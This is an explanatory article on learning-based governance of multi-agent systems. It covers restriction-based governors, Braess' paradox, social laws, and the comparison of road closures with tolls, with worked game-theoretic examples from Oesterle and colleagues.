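# Governance as a learning problem: training a rule-setter over self-interested agents that adapt

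## The rule-setter, the agents and their two learning loops

In the study of multi-agent systems, governance means influencing a group of independent decision-makers so that the system as a whole scores well on some stated measure. The decision-makers, or agents, may be people, firms or computer programs, and each pursues its own goals. In most early work, a designer fixed the rules in advance. In later work, the rule-setter can revise them in response to what the agents do, which makes choosing the rules a learning problem. The problem is difficult because the agents are learning too, and part of what they learn is how to respond to the rules. The field draws on game theory, machine learning and mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants. Researchers use many names for the rule-setter, including planner, principal, mediator, leader and regulator,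 all of which are covered by the term "governor".

*Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, by Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, opens with a typical case, a stock exchange on which trading programs place most of the orders. Each program trades for profit, and together they can produce high volatility and flash crashes, which are sudden and extreme price movements. The operator wants stable prices, but it also wants traders to find the exchange worth using, so it cannot dictate every order. It sees orders and prices but cannot read the programs, so it has to guess at their strategies. It can refuse orders. For example, it might bar orders above a certain size or far from the last traded price, and lift the bar once the market calms down. Oesterle and colleagues point out that agents who act strategically can exploit any fixed set of rules, which is a reason not to make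 the bar permanent, even though that would be simpler.

### Agents, governor and restrictions

A trader's policy is its way of choosing an action from what it observes. Its reward is a number that measures how well it is doing, here its profit. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. The aim is a high total reward over time, so an agent with a good policy may take a loss now to reach a better position. Later rewards usually count somewhat less towards the total than early ones.

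The standard model of several agents acting at once in a changing environment is a stochastic game. It has a set of states S (for the exchange, perhaps the outstanding orders and recent prices) and, for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function rᵢ. A transition function δ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. With a single agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning. With a single state, it becomes an ordinary game that one table of payoffs can describe. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, but it need not be good for anyone.

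Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, adds a governor to this model by defining two functions. The first is the governance utility u, which assigns a number to each state of the system, or to each state together with the actions taken in it. It may equal social welfare, the sum of the agents' utilities, or measure something no agent cares about, such as price stability or a city's toll revenue. The second is the rule-setting policy. For a governor that works by prohibition, this is a restriction function ρ, which takes the current state and returns the set of actions each agent may use. Each agent's policy then takes its observation and its permitted set as inputs, and gives every forbidden action probability zero. The degree of restriction is the share of actions the governor forbids. It ranges from 0 to just under 1, since at least one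 action must remain.

### A game that a ban improves

Taking options away from people can make them better off, as a small game from Oesterle shows. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and each cell gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
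| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent plays b, an agent gets a payoff of 3 from playing c and 2 from playing b. If the opponent plays c, the agent gets 1 from c and 0 from b. Action b is the better reply only to a, which neither agent has a reason to play. Both agents therefore end up playing c, and (c,c) is the only equilibrium. Each gets 1, so social welfare is 2, although both would get 2 at (b,b).

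If the governor now forbids both agents from playing c, two actions remain, and b is better than a whatever the opponent does. The agents therefore move to (b,b), and welfare rises to 4, the highest total in the table. The governor does this without paying anyone, and each agent still has a choice, though a rather nominal one, since a is never worth playing.

Forbidding a instead changes nothing, and the agents stay at (c,c). If b is forbidden, (c,c) is still an equilibrium, but so is (a,a), where both agents get nothing and neither can do better by switching alone. Banning a single action can therefore double welfare, leave it unchanged or reduce it to zero. Oesterle concludes more generally that the effect of an intervention need not be continuous, so the usual optimisation tools are unavailable. Gradient descent, for instance, needs a slope to follow. Searching through every rule is feasible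 only in tiny systems. With ten actions there are 1,023 non-empty permitted sets, and a governor that picks one of them for each of just 20 states has about 10⁶⁰ policies to choose from.

The ban on b also shows that a game may have several equilibria, and the governor cannot choose which of them the agents settle into. Oesterle therefore scores a restriction R by its worst outcome:

S(R) = the smallest u(a) over all joint actions a that are equilibria when only actions in R are allowed.

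This score is 2 for the first game with no ban, 4 with c forbidden and 0 with b forbidden. In Oesterle's second three-action game, forbidding action a raises the worst equilibrium welfare from 2 to 8. Oesterle presents this game as one in which no ban can help, because the agents already reach (c,c) with welfare 8. With the payoffs as printed, however, (a,a) is also an equilibrium, since each agent gets 1 there and would get 0 by deviating. A ban that applies equally to both agents cannot produce the highest total, 9, because that requires one agent to play b while the other plays c. Separate rules for each agent could. If agent 1 may play only a or b, and agent 2 only b or c, the only equilibrium is (b,c), with payoffs of 3 and 6. Agent 1 could reasonably object, since it gets 4 at (c,c).

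### One optimisation inside another

The governor's problem can now be written down. It looks for the rule-setting policy ρ that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ u(sₜ, aₜ) ], where the agents choose the actions aₜ by the policies π = L(ρ).

The sum runs over time steps t. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later results, and the expectation E averages over chance in the environment and in the agents' choices. L(ρ) is the behaviour the agents learn under ρ. The rule ρ can be a prohibition, a tax schedule, a payment or a written text.

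The two halves of the formula correspond to two loops. In the inner loop, the agents act and learn under the current rules, each for its own reward. In the outer loop, the governor observes the results and revises ρ to raise u. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and the followers respond. The textbook leader knows how the followers will respond and can use that to choose its strategy, whereas a governor mostly has to learn their responses by trying different rules.

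Much depends on what L(ρ) means, and it can mean three things. The simplest choice is an equilibrium of the game that ρ creates. If the governor knows the agents' rewards, it can then solve the problem by calculation and get definite answers, like those for the small game above. This choice also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, which learning agents do not always do; some cycle instead. If there are several equilibria, we also need a rule for which one counts, as in the worst-case score S(R).

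L(ρ) can instead be the outcome at which a particular learning procedure stops, given where the agents started and how long they trained. The procedure then determines which equilibrium counts, if the agents reach one at all. In the second game, agents who begin by playing a will probably stay there, and agents who begin with c will stay at c. However, the governor needs a complete training run to evaluate a single rule. Simulated agents can be reset for each run, though this takes a lot of computation, but it is impossible to put real traders back at the start and try again.

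Alternatively, the agents never stop learning, and L(ρ) is their behaviour over time, including early mistakes. In the first game, for example, suppose both agents have settled on c when the governor forbids it. On the first day they may not know whether a or b is better. If each picks one at random, average welfare is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5, less than the 2 they had before the ban. Welfare climbs to 4 only after some rounds of learning, so a governor that judged the ban by its first day would repeal the best rule available to it.

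### Why the target moves

From the governor's side, the agents and their environment can be treated as a single process. The governor imposes a restriction, the agents respond somehow, and a new state comes out. Oesterle and colleagues write the transition function of this combined process as

δ′(s, R) = δ(s, π(σ(s), R)),

where s is the current state, R the restriction, σ(s) what the agents observe in that state, π their policies and δ the original transition function. On this view the governor is simply one more reinforcement learner. Its actions are sets of permitted actions, its reward is u, and the agents have become part of its environment. It needs no model of how they think, so it can use standard algorithms that learn from experience alone.

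The original δ does not change over time, but δ′ contains the agents' policies, π. Oesterle and colleagues state that the governor's decision process is therefore stationary if and only if all the agents' policies are static. They think some systems may come close to this. Fully autonomous cars, for example, will probably need certification, and a certified car should not drift far from the behaviour that the authorities approved. Traders have no such obligation, so the exchange's limit on order size may calm the market in January but fail to do so in March, in exactly the same market conditions, because the traders have learned something in between.

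Some of this drift would happen under any rules, because the agents are getting better at what they do. The governor causes the rest, since the agents have to learn again after every rule change. Oesterle warns that the immediate result may be chaotic, in either direction, and that the real effect shows only once the agents have settled, if they settle at all. The governor therefore gets only one reliable observation per long interval, whereas reinforcement learning often needs thousands or millions of trials. No reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge in every non-stationary environment. In theory, the environment becomes stationary again if the state includes the agents' internal parameters and learning methods, because the probabilities for the next step are then fixed. But the exchange cannot look inside its traders' programs, so part of that state would be hidden from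 it.

Oesterle and colleagues describe how the two loops run together. At each time step, the governor receives the state and each agent's observation and returns a set of permitted actions for each agent. The agents choose from their sets, the environment moves to its next state, and the governor and agents receive their rewards. Only then do the governor and the agents update their policies. The governor does not update while the agents are acting, partly so that two agents who observe the same thing at the same time face the same restrictions, which the researchers regard as a minimal form of fairness. The two loops can run at different speeds, and Oesterle thinks it plausible that a governor should change its restrictions only after observing the current ones for many steps.

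### Where a governor can intervene, and why it might forbid

In a stochastic game, the governor can change what the agents observe, what rewards they receive, which actions they may take, or how their actions determine the next state. An exchange, for example, could delay publishing some orders, charge a fee on each trade, refuse certain orders, or change how it matches buyers with sellers. Oesterle considers changing observations or transitions somewhat artificial and of little practical use. That seems hasty for online platforms, whose operators routinely decide both what users see and what happens when they click. Still, most of the research concerns changing rewards and restricting actions.

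An economist would probably use payments. In the first game above, any fine above 1 for playing c has the same effect as the ban. The agents move to (b,b), and nobody ever pays the fine. A ban can be seen as an infinite fine. But the governor must know that the threshold is 1, and the fine must weigh equally on both agents. Suppose the fine is 2, but agent 2 is rich and feels it as a loss of only 0.2. Agent 1 gives up c. Agent 2 keeps playing c because it collects 3 against an opponent who plays b and loses only 0.2 to the fine, while agent 1, which obeyed the rule, gets nothing.

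This dependence on how much agents care about money is Oesterle's main objection to governing by reward. A traffic simulation in the same thesis supports the objection. On a random road network with 59 junctions, tolls and a single road closure each cut the average travel time by about 3%, but only the tolls made an agent's journey time depend on how much it valued money. (Closing a road can speed up traffic, an effect known as Braess' paradox.) Someone also has to fund the payments, and agents who understand how a payment scheme works can behave strategically to collect from it.

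Prohibition has its own drawbacks. A ban stops everyone, whereas a fee lets a trader with an unusually good reason pay and go ahead. A ban also has to be enforced. A digital platform can do this easily because every action reaches it as a message that it can reject, but in the physical world agents can often just disobey. Finally, a governor who forbids can do without knowing the agents' rewards if u is something an outsider can measure, such as the stability of prices. If u is social welfare, the governor still needs to know how well off the agents are, if only to tell whether its bans are working.

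### Social laws and electronic institutions

The idea of governing programs by restricting them is older than most of the learning methods. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. One programmer could not be expected to plan for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would have little time for anything else. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested having every robot keep to the right of the path, which would prevent head-on collisions without negotiation or central control.

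Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition on the state under which that action is forbidden. This amounts to a restriction function. A law is useful if each agent can always find a legal plan that takes it from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of robots on a square grid of n by n cells. Their simplest traffic law sends all robots along one fixed loop through every cell. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel through the whole grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach a neighbouring cell. A more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, with first come, first served at the junctions. The robots must be able to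 sense their immediate neighbours, but they can plan routes that are close to the best possible.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. This did not trouble them much, because a law "need only be computed once", as long as the system does not change. When several laws are useful, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes choosing among them by minimality and simplicity. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that the theory also took obedience for granted, and that when different designers build the agents, some agents may find a given law irrational to follow.

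Research on electronic institutions applied the same idea to open systems, where anyone's agent may join. An electronic institution is a software environment that carries all the agents' messages and sets what they may and may not do. At first, designers fixed its rules in advance, too. In *Towards Self-configuration in Autonomic Electronic Institutions*, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2007) gave the institution explicit goals and a function that maps its current norms, its goals and its observations to new norms. They considered learning that function the hard part.

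The test case was a junction of two roads without traffic lights. Ten simulated cars each started with 40 points and lost some as a fine if they failed to give way to the right. They obeyed this norm with probability 0.5, or 0.9 if the fine exceeded a threshold. The institution aimed to keep collisions low and could change only the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines the better ones, searched for a good fine. In each generation it tried ten fines and scored each by the average number of collisions in ten simulations of 5,000 steps. For three populations of cars with thresholds of 5, 10 and 14, the algorithm arrived at fines of 14, 12 and 15.

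Bou and colleagues note that any fine above the threshold works equally well, which explains why the first of those numbers looks odd. The objective is flat on both sides of the threshold and jumps where they meet, a discontinuity like the one in the three-action game. Nothing in the objective favors a fine of 6 over one of 14.

Oesterle credits this line of work with moving the making of norms from design time to run time. The 2007 experiment did so only in part, because the search took place in simulation, separately for each population, and the institution did not revise its fine while a population was using the junction. In *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar then turned to a method that reuses solutions from similar past cases, which suits an institution that has a new population and no time for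 a fresh search. The 2007 experiment had an outer loop but no learning in the inner one, since the cars only compared the fine with a fixed threshold. Bou and colleagues left how norms and agents' strategies might evolve together to future work.

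## Closing roads: finding the best restriction by search

In the three-action game, banning one action doubled welfare. The best-known example of this effect is Braess' paradox (1968), in which adding a road to a network makes every journey longer.

Suppose that many drivers travel from junction 0 to junction 3, through junction 1, junction 2 or both. The roads from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are narrow. Each takes 2 + 6x minutes, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. The roads from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3 are long but wide, and take 10 minutes in any traffic. A one-minute link runs from 1 to 2. (These times reproduce the totals that Oesterle reports for the network.)

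With the link closed, half the drivers go through junction 1 and half through junction 2. Each spends 5 minutes on a narrow road and 10 on a wide one, for a total of 15. With the link open, a driver at junction 1 can take it and then the narrow road to junction 3. This takes at most 1 + 8 = 9 minutes, against 10 on the wide road. For the same reason, the quickest way from junction 0 to junction 2 is now through junction 1. Everyone therefore takes the route 0→1→2→3, which fills both narrow roads and takes 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 minutes. Every driver would save 2 minutes if nobody used the link, but a driver who switches back to a wide road alone needs 18 minutes.

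A closure can also help some drivers without slowing the rest. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives an example with three towns. Drivers from town 1 to town 3 can take a direct road in 60 minutes or, when there is no queue, go through town 2 in 45 (15 to town 2, then 30 to town 3). They crowd onto the second route until a queue between towns 2 and 3 makes it take 60 minutes too. Drivers who start in town 2 then need 45 minutes to reach town 3 instead of 30. Closing the road from town 1 to town 2 cuts their trip back to 30 minutes, and drivers from town 1 still take 60.

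It is less clear how often real networks behave like this. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites a 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that the paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks. Oesterle points out that the proof depends on a carefully chosen amount of traffic, and that other studies suggest the paradox is much rarer when the amount is random.

### When the best closure depends on who is driving

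In Braess' network the governor could close the link permanently. Oesterle therefore builds a "Double Braess" network, which adds junctions A and B and connects them to junctions 0 and 2. The road from 0 to 2 is now one of the wide roads that half of the drivers from 0 to 3 should use, but drivers from A to B are tempted to use it as a link and would be better off without it. The table shows the travel times at equilibrium when all trips run from 0 to 3, and when all run from A to B.

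| Roads closed | Trips from 0 to 3 | Trips from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| (1,2) | 15 | 26 |
| (0,2) | 17 | 25 |
| (1,2) and (0,2) | 18 | 24 |

The best rule for each group makes the other group slower than no rule at all. If the governor closes (1,2) because most drivers are going from 0 to 3, and demand then shifts to trips from A to B, the closure adds a minute to each driver's trip. Closing both roads would instead shorten each trip by a minute. A fixed rule therefore fails when behaviour changes, even if it was the best rule when the governor chose it. If demand followed a known daily pattern, a timetable of closures would be enough. Otherwise, the governor has to watch the traffic and use a rule-setting policy that takes current demand as an input.

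### Why good closures are hard to find

The A-to-B column also shows why a governor cannot rely on testing closures one at a time. Closing (1,2) alone makes these trips slower, because drivers move to the road from 0 to 2, which takes a minute more. Closing (0,2) alone changes nothing, because nobody was using it. The trips get faster only when both roads are closed. A governor that tested each closure separately and kept only those that helped would leave both roads open.

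Closing a road, like banning an action in the three-action game, may change nothing or reroute every driver. The governor may therefore have to try every combination of closures. Braess' network, with five roads, has 32 combinations, and a network of 100 roads has about 10³⁰.

Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty in general. Tim Roughgarden proved in *On the severity of Braess's paradox* (2006) that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for choosing closures can guarantee travel times within a factor of less than n/2 of the best achievable, where n is the number of junctions. For 100 junctions, that factor is 50. "Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

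The guarantee is much better if the travel time on each road grows linearly with traffic, as in the examples above. Selfish driving then produces at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total travel time, so a governor that closes no roads leaves the total at most a third above that minimum. The lecture slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020) prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than this "trivial algorithm" of closing nothing, again unless P = NP. These results describe the worst case, and a particular city may be easier.

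An easier question is whether a network's layout could produce the paradox under some pattern of traffic. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) calls a layout vulnerable if it could. Its companion paper, *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026), gives a method for repeating the check as a network gains roads. The average time per addition grows only in proportion to the number of roads. A governor could use this method to learn where the paradox can occur, but not which roads to close. The incremental paper conjectures that even finding the smallest set of roads whose removal makes a network safe is NP-hard.

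### An exact search for simple games

An exact answer is possible in small, well-understood games. Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, consider one-shot games in which each agent chooses a number from an interval, such as a quantity to produce. The governor may forbid any collection of sub-intervals, but must forbid the same ones for everybody. It looks for the restriction R that maximizes S(R), the welfare of the worst equilibrium under R.

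There are infinitely many such restrictions, but the search is manageable because a ban can improve on the worst equilibrium only if it forbids at least one action that some agent takes there. Suppose the governor bans only actions that no agent uses at a given equilibrium. Each agent can still do what it was doing, and any switch that is still legal was already available and would not have made the agent better off, so the equilibrium survives.

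The algorithm also needs an equilibrium oracle, Oesterle and Sharon's term for a procedure that takes a restriction and returns the worst equilibrium under it. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start with no restriction and ask the oracle for the worst equilibrium.
2. List the actions that the agents take in it. With two agents there are at most two.
3. For each of these actions, form a tentative restriction by also banning a small neighbourhood around it, which extends a distance ε to either side.
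4. Ask the oracle for the worst equilibrium under each tentative restriction. Remember the best restriction found so far, and add the new ones to a queue unless the search has already met them.
5. Take the next restriction from the queue and repeat from step 2, until the queue is empty.

The algorithm explores the resulting tree of ever stricter rules level by level. Oesterle and Sharon prove that it finds an optimal restriction if every restricted game has an equilibrium and ε is small enough. They show that, until the algorithm finds an optimum, the queue always contains a restriction that further bans can make optimal. By the fact above, at least one action in that restriction's worst equilibrium must be illegal in the optimum, and step 3 bans each of the actions in that equilibrium in turn.

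Both conditions limit the method. The theorem does not specify how small ε must be, although changing it fivefold in the experiments altered welfare by less than 1%. A ban can also leave a game with no equilibrium in which agents choose definite actions, and the algorithm does not handle randomised ones. The oracle is the more demanding condition, because finding an equilibrium is hard in general. Oesterle and Sharon construct an oracle for two agents whose payoffs are quadratic functions of their actions. It solves for the unrestricted equilibrium directly. If the restriction forbids that point, it has the agents take turns playing their best allowed replies and collects the points where they settle.

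The first test was the Cournot game, a model from 1838 in which two firms choose the quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good to make. If the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 12 to make, a firm whose rival makes q units earns most by making 54 − q/2. In the only equilibrium, both firms make 36 units and earn 1,296 each. If both made 27, they would earn 1,458 each, or 12.5% more, but either firm could then earn still more by making 40.5 while the other stayed at 27.

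A cap of 27 would solve this, but Oesterle and Sharon derive a milder optimal rule that bans only the range from 27 to 54, a quarter of the quantities between 0 and 108. A firm that would like to make 40.5 then has to choose between 27 and 54, which are equally profitable. The ban has to extend slightly beyond 54, because if it stops exactly there, one firm making 54 and the other 27 is also an equilibrium, with a joint profit of 2,187. The firms made 2,592 with no rule, and they make 2,916 with the extended ban. The milder rule leaves the firms less freedom than its degree of restriction suggests, since no firm ever wants to make more than 54.

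In the experiments, the algorithm came close to these predictions for markets of many sizes, with a gain of about 12.5% and a degree of restriction of about 25%. For the smallest market, the theoretical limit on the search was about 2¹⁰⁰ restrictions, but the algorithm needed only 912 calls to the oracle. The number of calls grew with the square of the market's size because the banned range in this game is always a single gap, which two numbers can describe. It may grow faster in games with more complicated bans.

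The restriction raises the price from 48 to 66, and the two firms together now make 54 units, exactly what a monopolist or a profit-maximizing cartel would choose. Buyers are worse off, but social welfare doesn't include them because they are not agents in the game.

The second test was a continuous version of Braess' network. Two agents, such as haulage firms, each control half the traffic and decide what share of it to send over the link. When the wide roads take 11 minutes, each firm sends three-quarters of its lorries over the link, and the average journey takes 15.75 minutes. Closing the link would reduce the average to 15 minutes, but the best restriction, which caps each firm's share at one quarter, reduces it to 14.75. Oesterle and Sharon varied how attractive the wide roads were, and the algorithm's results were close to the optimum throughout.

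In both games the governor knew the agents' payoff functions exactly. Oesterle and Sharon note that a governor that does not know these functions has to infer them from the agents' behaviour and search for restrictions during play.

### Closures compared with tolls

Economists usually recommend tolls for congested roads. Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *RAISE the Bar*, compared the two approaches in a traffic simulation. Cars move step by step through a network, and at each junction a car chooses its next road by computing the shortest route to its destination from current travel times. A car that arrives starts again from its origin. The travel time on a road with f cars is

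l(f) = a + b(f/c)ᵈ,

where a is the time on an empty road, c is a measure of capacity, and b and d determine how quickly congestion builds up.

The tolls follow a scheme called Δ-tolling. In every time step, each road's toll becomes

R · d · (l(f) − l(0)) + (1 − R) · (previous toll),

where R sets how quickly the toll reacts. The term d(l(f) − l(0)) is the total delay that one more car causes to the other cars on the road. A driver who pays it therefore takes into account the harm to everyone else, which selfish route choice ignores. Each driver i minimises travel time plus vᵢ times the tolls along the route. The number vᵢ is the driver's value of money, and it was 0, 1, 2 or 5 with equal probability. A driver with a value of 0 ignores tolls altogether. A high value means that money is scarce, so that the driver accepts a long detour to save a small toll.

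On the random network with 59 junctions, the closure and the tolls each saved about 3%, but they distributed travel time differently among drivers. Under tolls, each additional unit of vᵢ was associated with 0.74 more time steps on the road, so drivers with the highest vᵢ spent nearly four steps longer than those with the lowest, on journeys that averaged roughly 17 steps. With the closure, or with no governor, travel time hardly varied with vᵢ. On two smaller random networks in Oesterle's thesis, the increases under tolls were 0.52 and 0.51 steps per unit of vᵢ.

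Oesterle and colleagues also tested a family of larger networks that extend the Double Braess idea, so that each pair of origin and destination has its own best set of closures. In these networks, closures did better than tolls by a few percentage points, because the toll depends on congestion and the roads that cause the paradox are never congested. The one-minute link in Braess' network takes a minute however many drivers use it, so its toll is always zero. The scheme can only discourage drivers from using it by charging heavily for the roads that lead to and from it. Tolls were unfair in these networks too, giving longer journeys to drivers with a high value of money in the smaller networks and to those with a low value in the larger ones.

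The comparison favours closures because Oesterle and colleagues did not ask the governor to find them. The best closures in the Braess networks were already known, and they picked the 59-junction network by random search because closing a single road helped there. The tolls were set without such knowledge and adjusted in response to congestion. In a network without the paradox, no closure would help, but a toll might still spread the traffic better. The experiment therefore shows how well a closure can work once somebody has found it. Roughgarden's result suggests that finding it may be the harder part.

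Oesterle and colleagues also count the tolls as a cost, and on that measure tolling does much worse. This seems too harsh, since the authority collects the money and could pay it back, for example in equal shares. Pricing also doesn't have to be unfair. A summary published by IPAM (2024), a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, describes research on pricing schemes that leave nobody worse off or optimise a measure of equity based on income. It also describes tradable mobility credits, where the authority limits the total amount of travel and people buy and sell the right to it. Who benefits then depends on how the authority distributes the credits.

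Closures are fair between rich and poor drivers, but not between drivers making different journeys. In the Double Braess network, closing (1,2) saves two minutes for a driver going from 0 to 3 but adds one minute for a driver going from A to B. The regression on the value of money cannot detect this kind of inequality.

### The same rule for everyone

Oesterle and Sharon require identical restrictions for all agents because individual restrictions could leave the agents with no decisions to make, and the governor would have to justify treating them differently. With individual restrictions, the governor's task would be easy in theory, since it could work out the best combination of actions and allow each agent only its action in that combination.

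As in the second three-action game, this requirement can rule out the best outcome when that outcome needs agents to do different things. Oesterle and Sharon illustrate this with a two-driver version of Braess' paradox, in which routes a and c avoid the link and route b uses it. Without restrictions, both drivers choose b and get a payoff of 1 each. If the governor bans b for both, one takes a and the other c, and they get 2 each, for a total of 4. The highest total is 5, which requires exactly one driver to use b. No uniform rule can achieve this, because both drivers will take b if it is allowed and neither can if it is banned.

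Oesterle calls games of this kind contribution games, as opposed to coordination games, where everyone should do the same thing. Keeping a steady speed in heavy traffic requires coordination, while in route choice drivers should usually take different routes. Drivers may still spread out on their own, as they do in Braess' network once the link is closed, but a uniform restriction cannot assign different drivers to different routes.

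Oesterle suggests two kinds of rule that might work. The first, a conditional restriction, applies the same test to everyone, but the result depends on the agent's situation. For example, a motorway might admit only cars that will stay on it for more than 20 miles, which sends local traffic to other roads. The governor has to be able to check how far each car will go, and drivers have a reason to lie about it.

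A randomised restriction uses chance to decide who is let through. The entrance to the motorway might open for each arriving car with a probability of 30%, so that in heavy traffic about 30% of the cars get in. In the two-driver game, the governor could toss a coin to decide who may use b. The total would then be 5, and each driver could expect 2.5 instead of 2. Such a rule is fair on average, but not on any given day.

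The gain may also be small. In the network at the start of this section, the best lottery would let one driver in six use the link. Those drivers would need 12 minutes and the others 15.5, for an average of about 14.9. Everyone needs 15 minutes when the link is closed, so the lottery would cut the average by about five seconds but add half a minute for five drivers in six. Drivers who lost the draw might turn round and try again.

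The governor can also limit places rather than actions. In a simulation by Oesterle, drivers choose between two car parks with ten spaces each, one slightly closer to where most people want to go. With all the spaces open, most cars head for the closer car park and block the road to it. Social welfare is highest when the governor closes four of the closer car park's ten spaces. Every driver may still go to either car park, but some no longer find the closer one worth the trip, so the traffic divides.

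## A governor trained by reinforcement learning to forbid actions

In the traffic experiments, the right roads to close were already known, and the exact search for restrictions requires the agents' payoff functions. A governor without either kind of information can still observe what the agents do and adjust its bans accordingly. Researchers at the University of Mannheim built several such governors between 2021 and 2024, the earliest of which uses little more than counting.

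### Counting past actions

*Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (Pernpeintner, 2021) describes a governor for a simulated smart home. ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems.) Seven binary variables describe the house: time of day, occupancy, window, blinds, heating, lights and alarm. At each step, every agent may switch one of the last five or do nothing. The governor must prevent the heating from running while the window is open.

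The governor predicts the agents' actions from past actions alone and does not try to infer what the agents want. Oesterle, whose thesis gives a longer account of the method, explains that an agent may choose an action only because it expects another agent to do something else, so its goals are hard to infer from its choices.

1. For each agent and each state of the house, the governor counts how often the agent has chosen each of its six actions. It uses these shares as the probabilities of the agent's next choice. In a state it has never seen, it treats all six actions as equally likely.
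2. It multiplies the agents' probabilities to get the probability of every combination of actions.
3. It multiplies each of these by the cost of the state that the combination leads to, which is 1 if the heating is on with the window open and 0 otherwise. The sum is the expected harm.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the governor looks for the single action, by one particular agent, whose combinations contribute most to it. It forbids that action and deletes those combinations from the sum. It can never forbid doing nothing.
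5. It repeats step 4 until the sum is no higher than the threshold. The agents then act, and the governor adds their choices to its counts.

The governor must know how each combination of actions affects the house. It also assumes that agents choose independently of each other within a time step, and that when it forbids an action, the agent's remaining actions keep their relative probabilities. The second assumption is often wrong for agents with goals. Suppose an agent opens the window 60% of the time, switches the lights 30% of the time and turns off the heating 10% of the time. If the governor forbids opening the window, it predicts that the agent will switch the lights three times as often as it turns off the heating. But if the agent was opening the window because the house was too hot, it will probably turn off the heating.

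Oesterle offers a proof that the algorithm brings expected harm down to the threshold, provided that doing nothing is safe enough, and that no less restrictive rule would do so. Neither claim holds in general. The sum can understate the harm because the algorithm does not rescale the probabilities after a ban. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an agent takes one harmful action with probability 0.8, another with probability 0.05 and a harmless one with probability 0.15. The governor forbids the more common harmful action, which lowers the sum to 0.05, and stops. Under the governor's own assumption, however, the agent now takes the other harmful action with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. Rescaling after every ban would correct this error.

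The bans can also be stricter than necessary. Suppose the heating is on and the window is shut. Agent 1 switches the lights 90% of the time, agents 2 and 3 each open the window half the time, and all three otherwise do nothing. The window then has a 75% chance of being opened. Combinations in which agent 1 switches the lights contribute 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to the expected harm, while those in which agent 2 opens the window contribute only 0.5. The governor therefore first forbids agent 1 to switch the lights, although doing so doesn't cause the harm. With the threshold that Oesterle used for three agents, about 0.007, it then forbids agents 2 and 3 to open the window. This makes the ban on the lights unnecessary, but the algorithm never reverses a ban within a step.

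The experiments used two, three or five agents whose behaviour the researcher drew at random and then fixed. Some always took the same action in a given state, and others chose by fixed probabilities. Without a governor, the house was in a forbidden state about 25% of the time. On average over ten runs, the governor reduced this substantially in every setting. Violations and bans both became rarer over the 100 steps as the governor's predictions improved. The benefit tended to shrink with more agents. Oesterle suspects this is because their behaviour spreads over so many combinations that no single action stands out as dangerous. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of agents, from 7,776 combinations for five to about 60 million for ten.

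None of these agents learned, so the governor was predicting a fixed pattern. An agent that adapts could exploit the counts, because old observations count as much as new ones. After 99 harmless choices and one harmful one, the governor estimates the risk at 1%, even if the agent has permanently changed its behaviour. Bans also lapse over time. While an action is forbidden, its count stays the same and the counts of the agent's other actions rise, so the forbidden action's estimated probability falls until the governor permits it again, even if the agent would still take it.

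A permanent ban has the opposite defect. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares agents that learn from experience what people disapprove of with agents that have a built-in prohibition. The learning agents break the rule less and less often, but the probability never reaches zero. Agents with the prohibition never break it, but they cannot find out if it was a mistake. The counting governor at least retests its bans from time to time, though only by accident.

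### A reinforcement learner that sets the rules

In 2022, Oesterle and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a governor that learns by trial and error which actions to permit. They call the combination of governor, agents and environment a Governed Multi-Agent System. At each time step, the governor deals with the agents one at a time. It receives the state and one agent's observation and returns a set of permitted actions, and that agent chooses from the set before the governor turns to the next. All the chosen actions then take effect together, and the governor and the agents update their policies.

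With 20 agents, the governor makes 20 decisions in each time step and receives a single reward for all of them. It can start by restricting actions at random or by permitting everything. Because the agents may change at any time, there is no separate training phase, and the governor keeps learning for as long as the system runs.

Each decision selects a subset of the actions. A neural network can make this choice with a separate yes-or-no output for each action, so ten actions need only ten outputs, rather than one for every possible subset.

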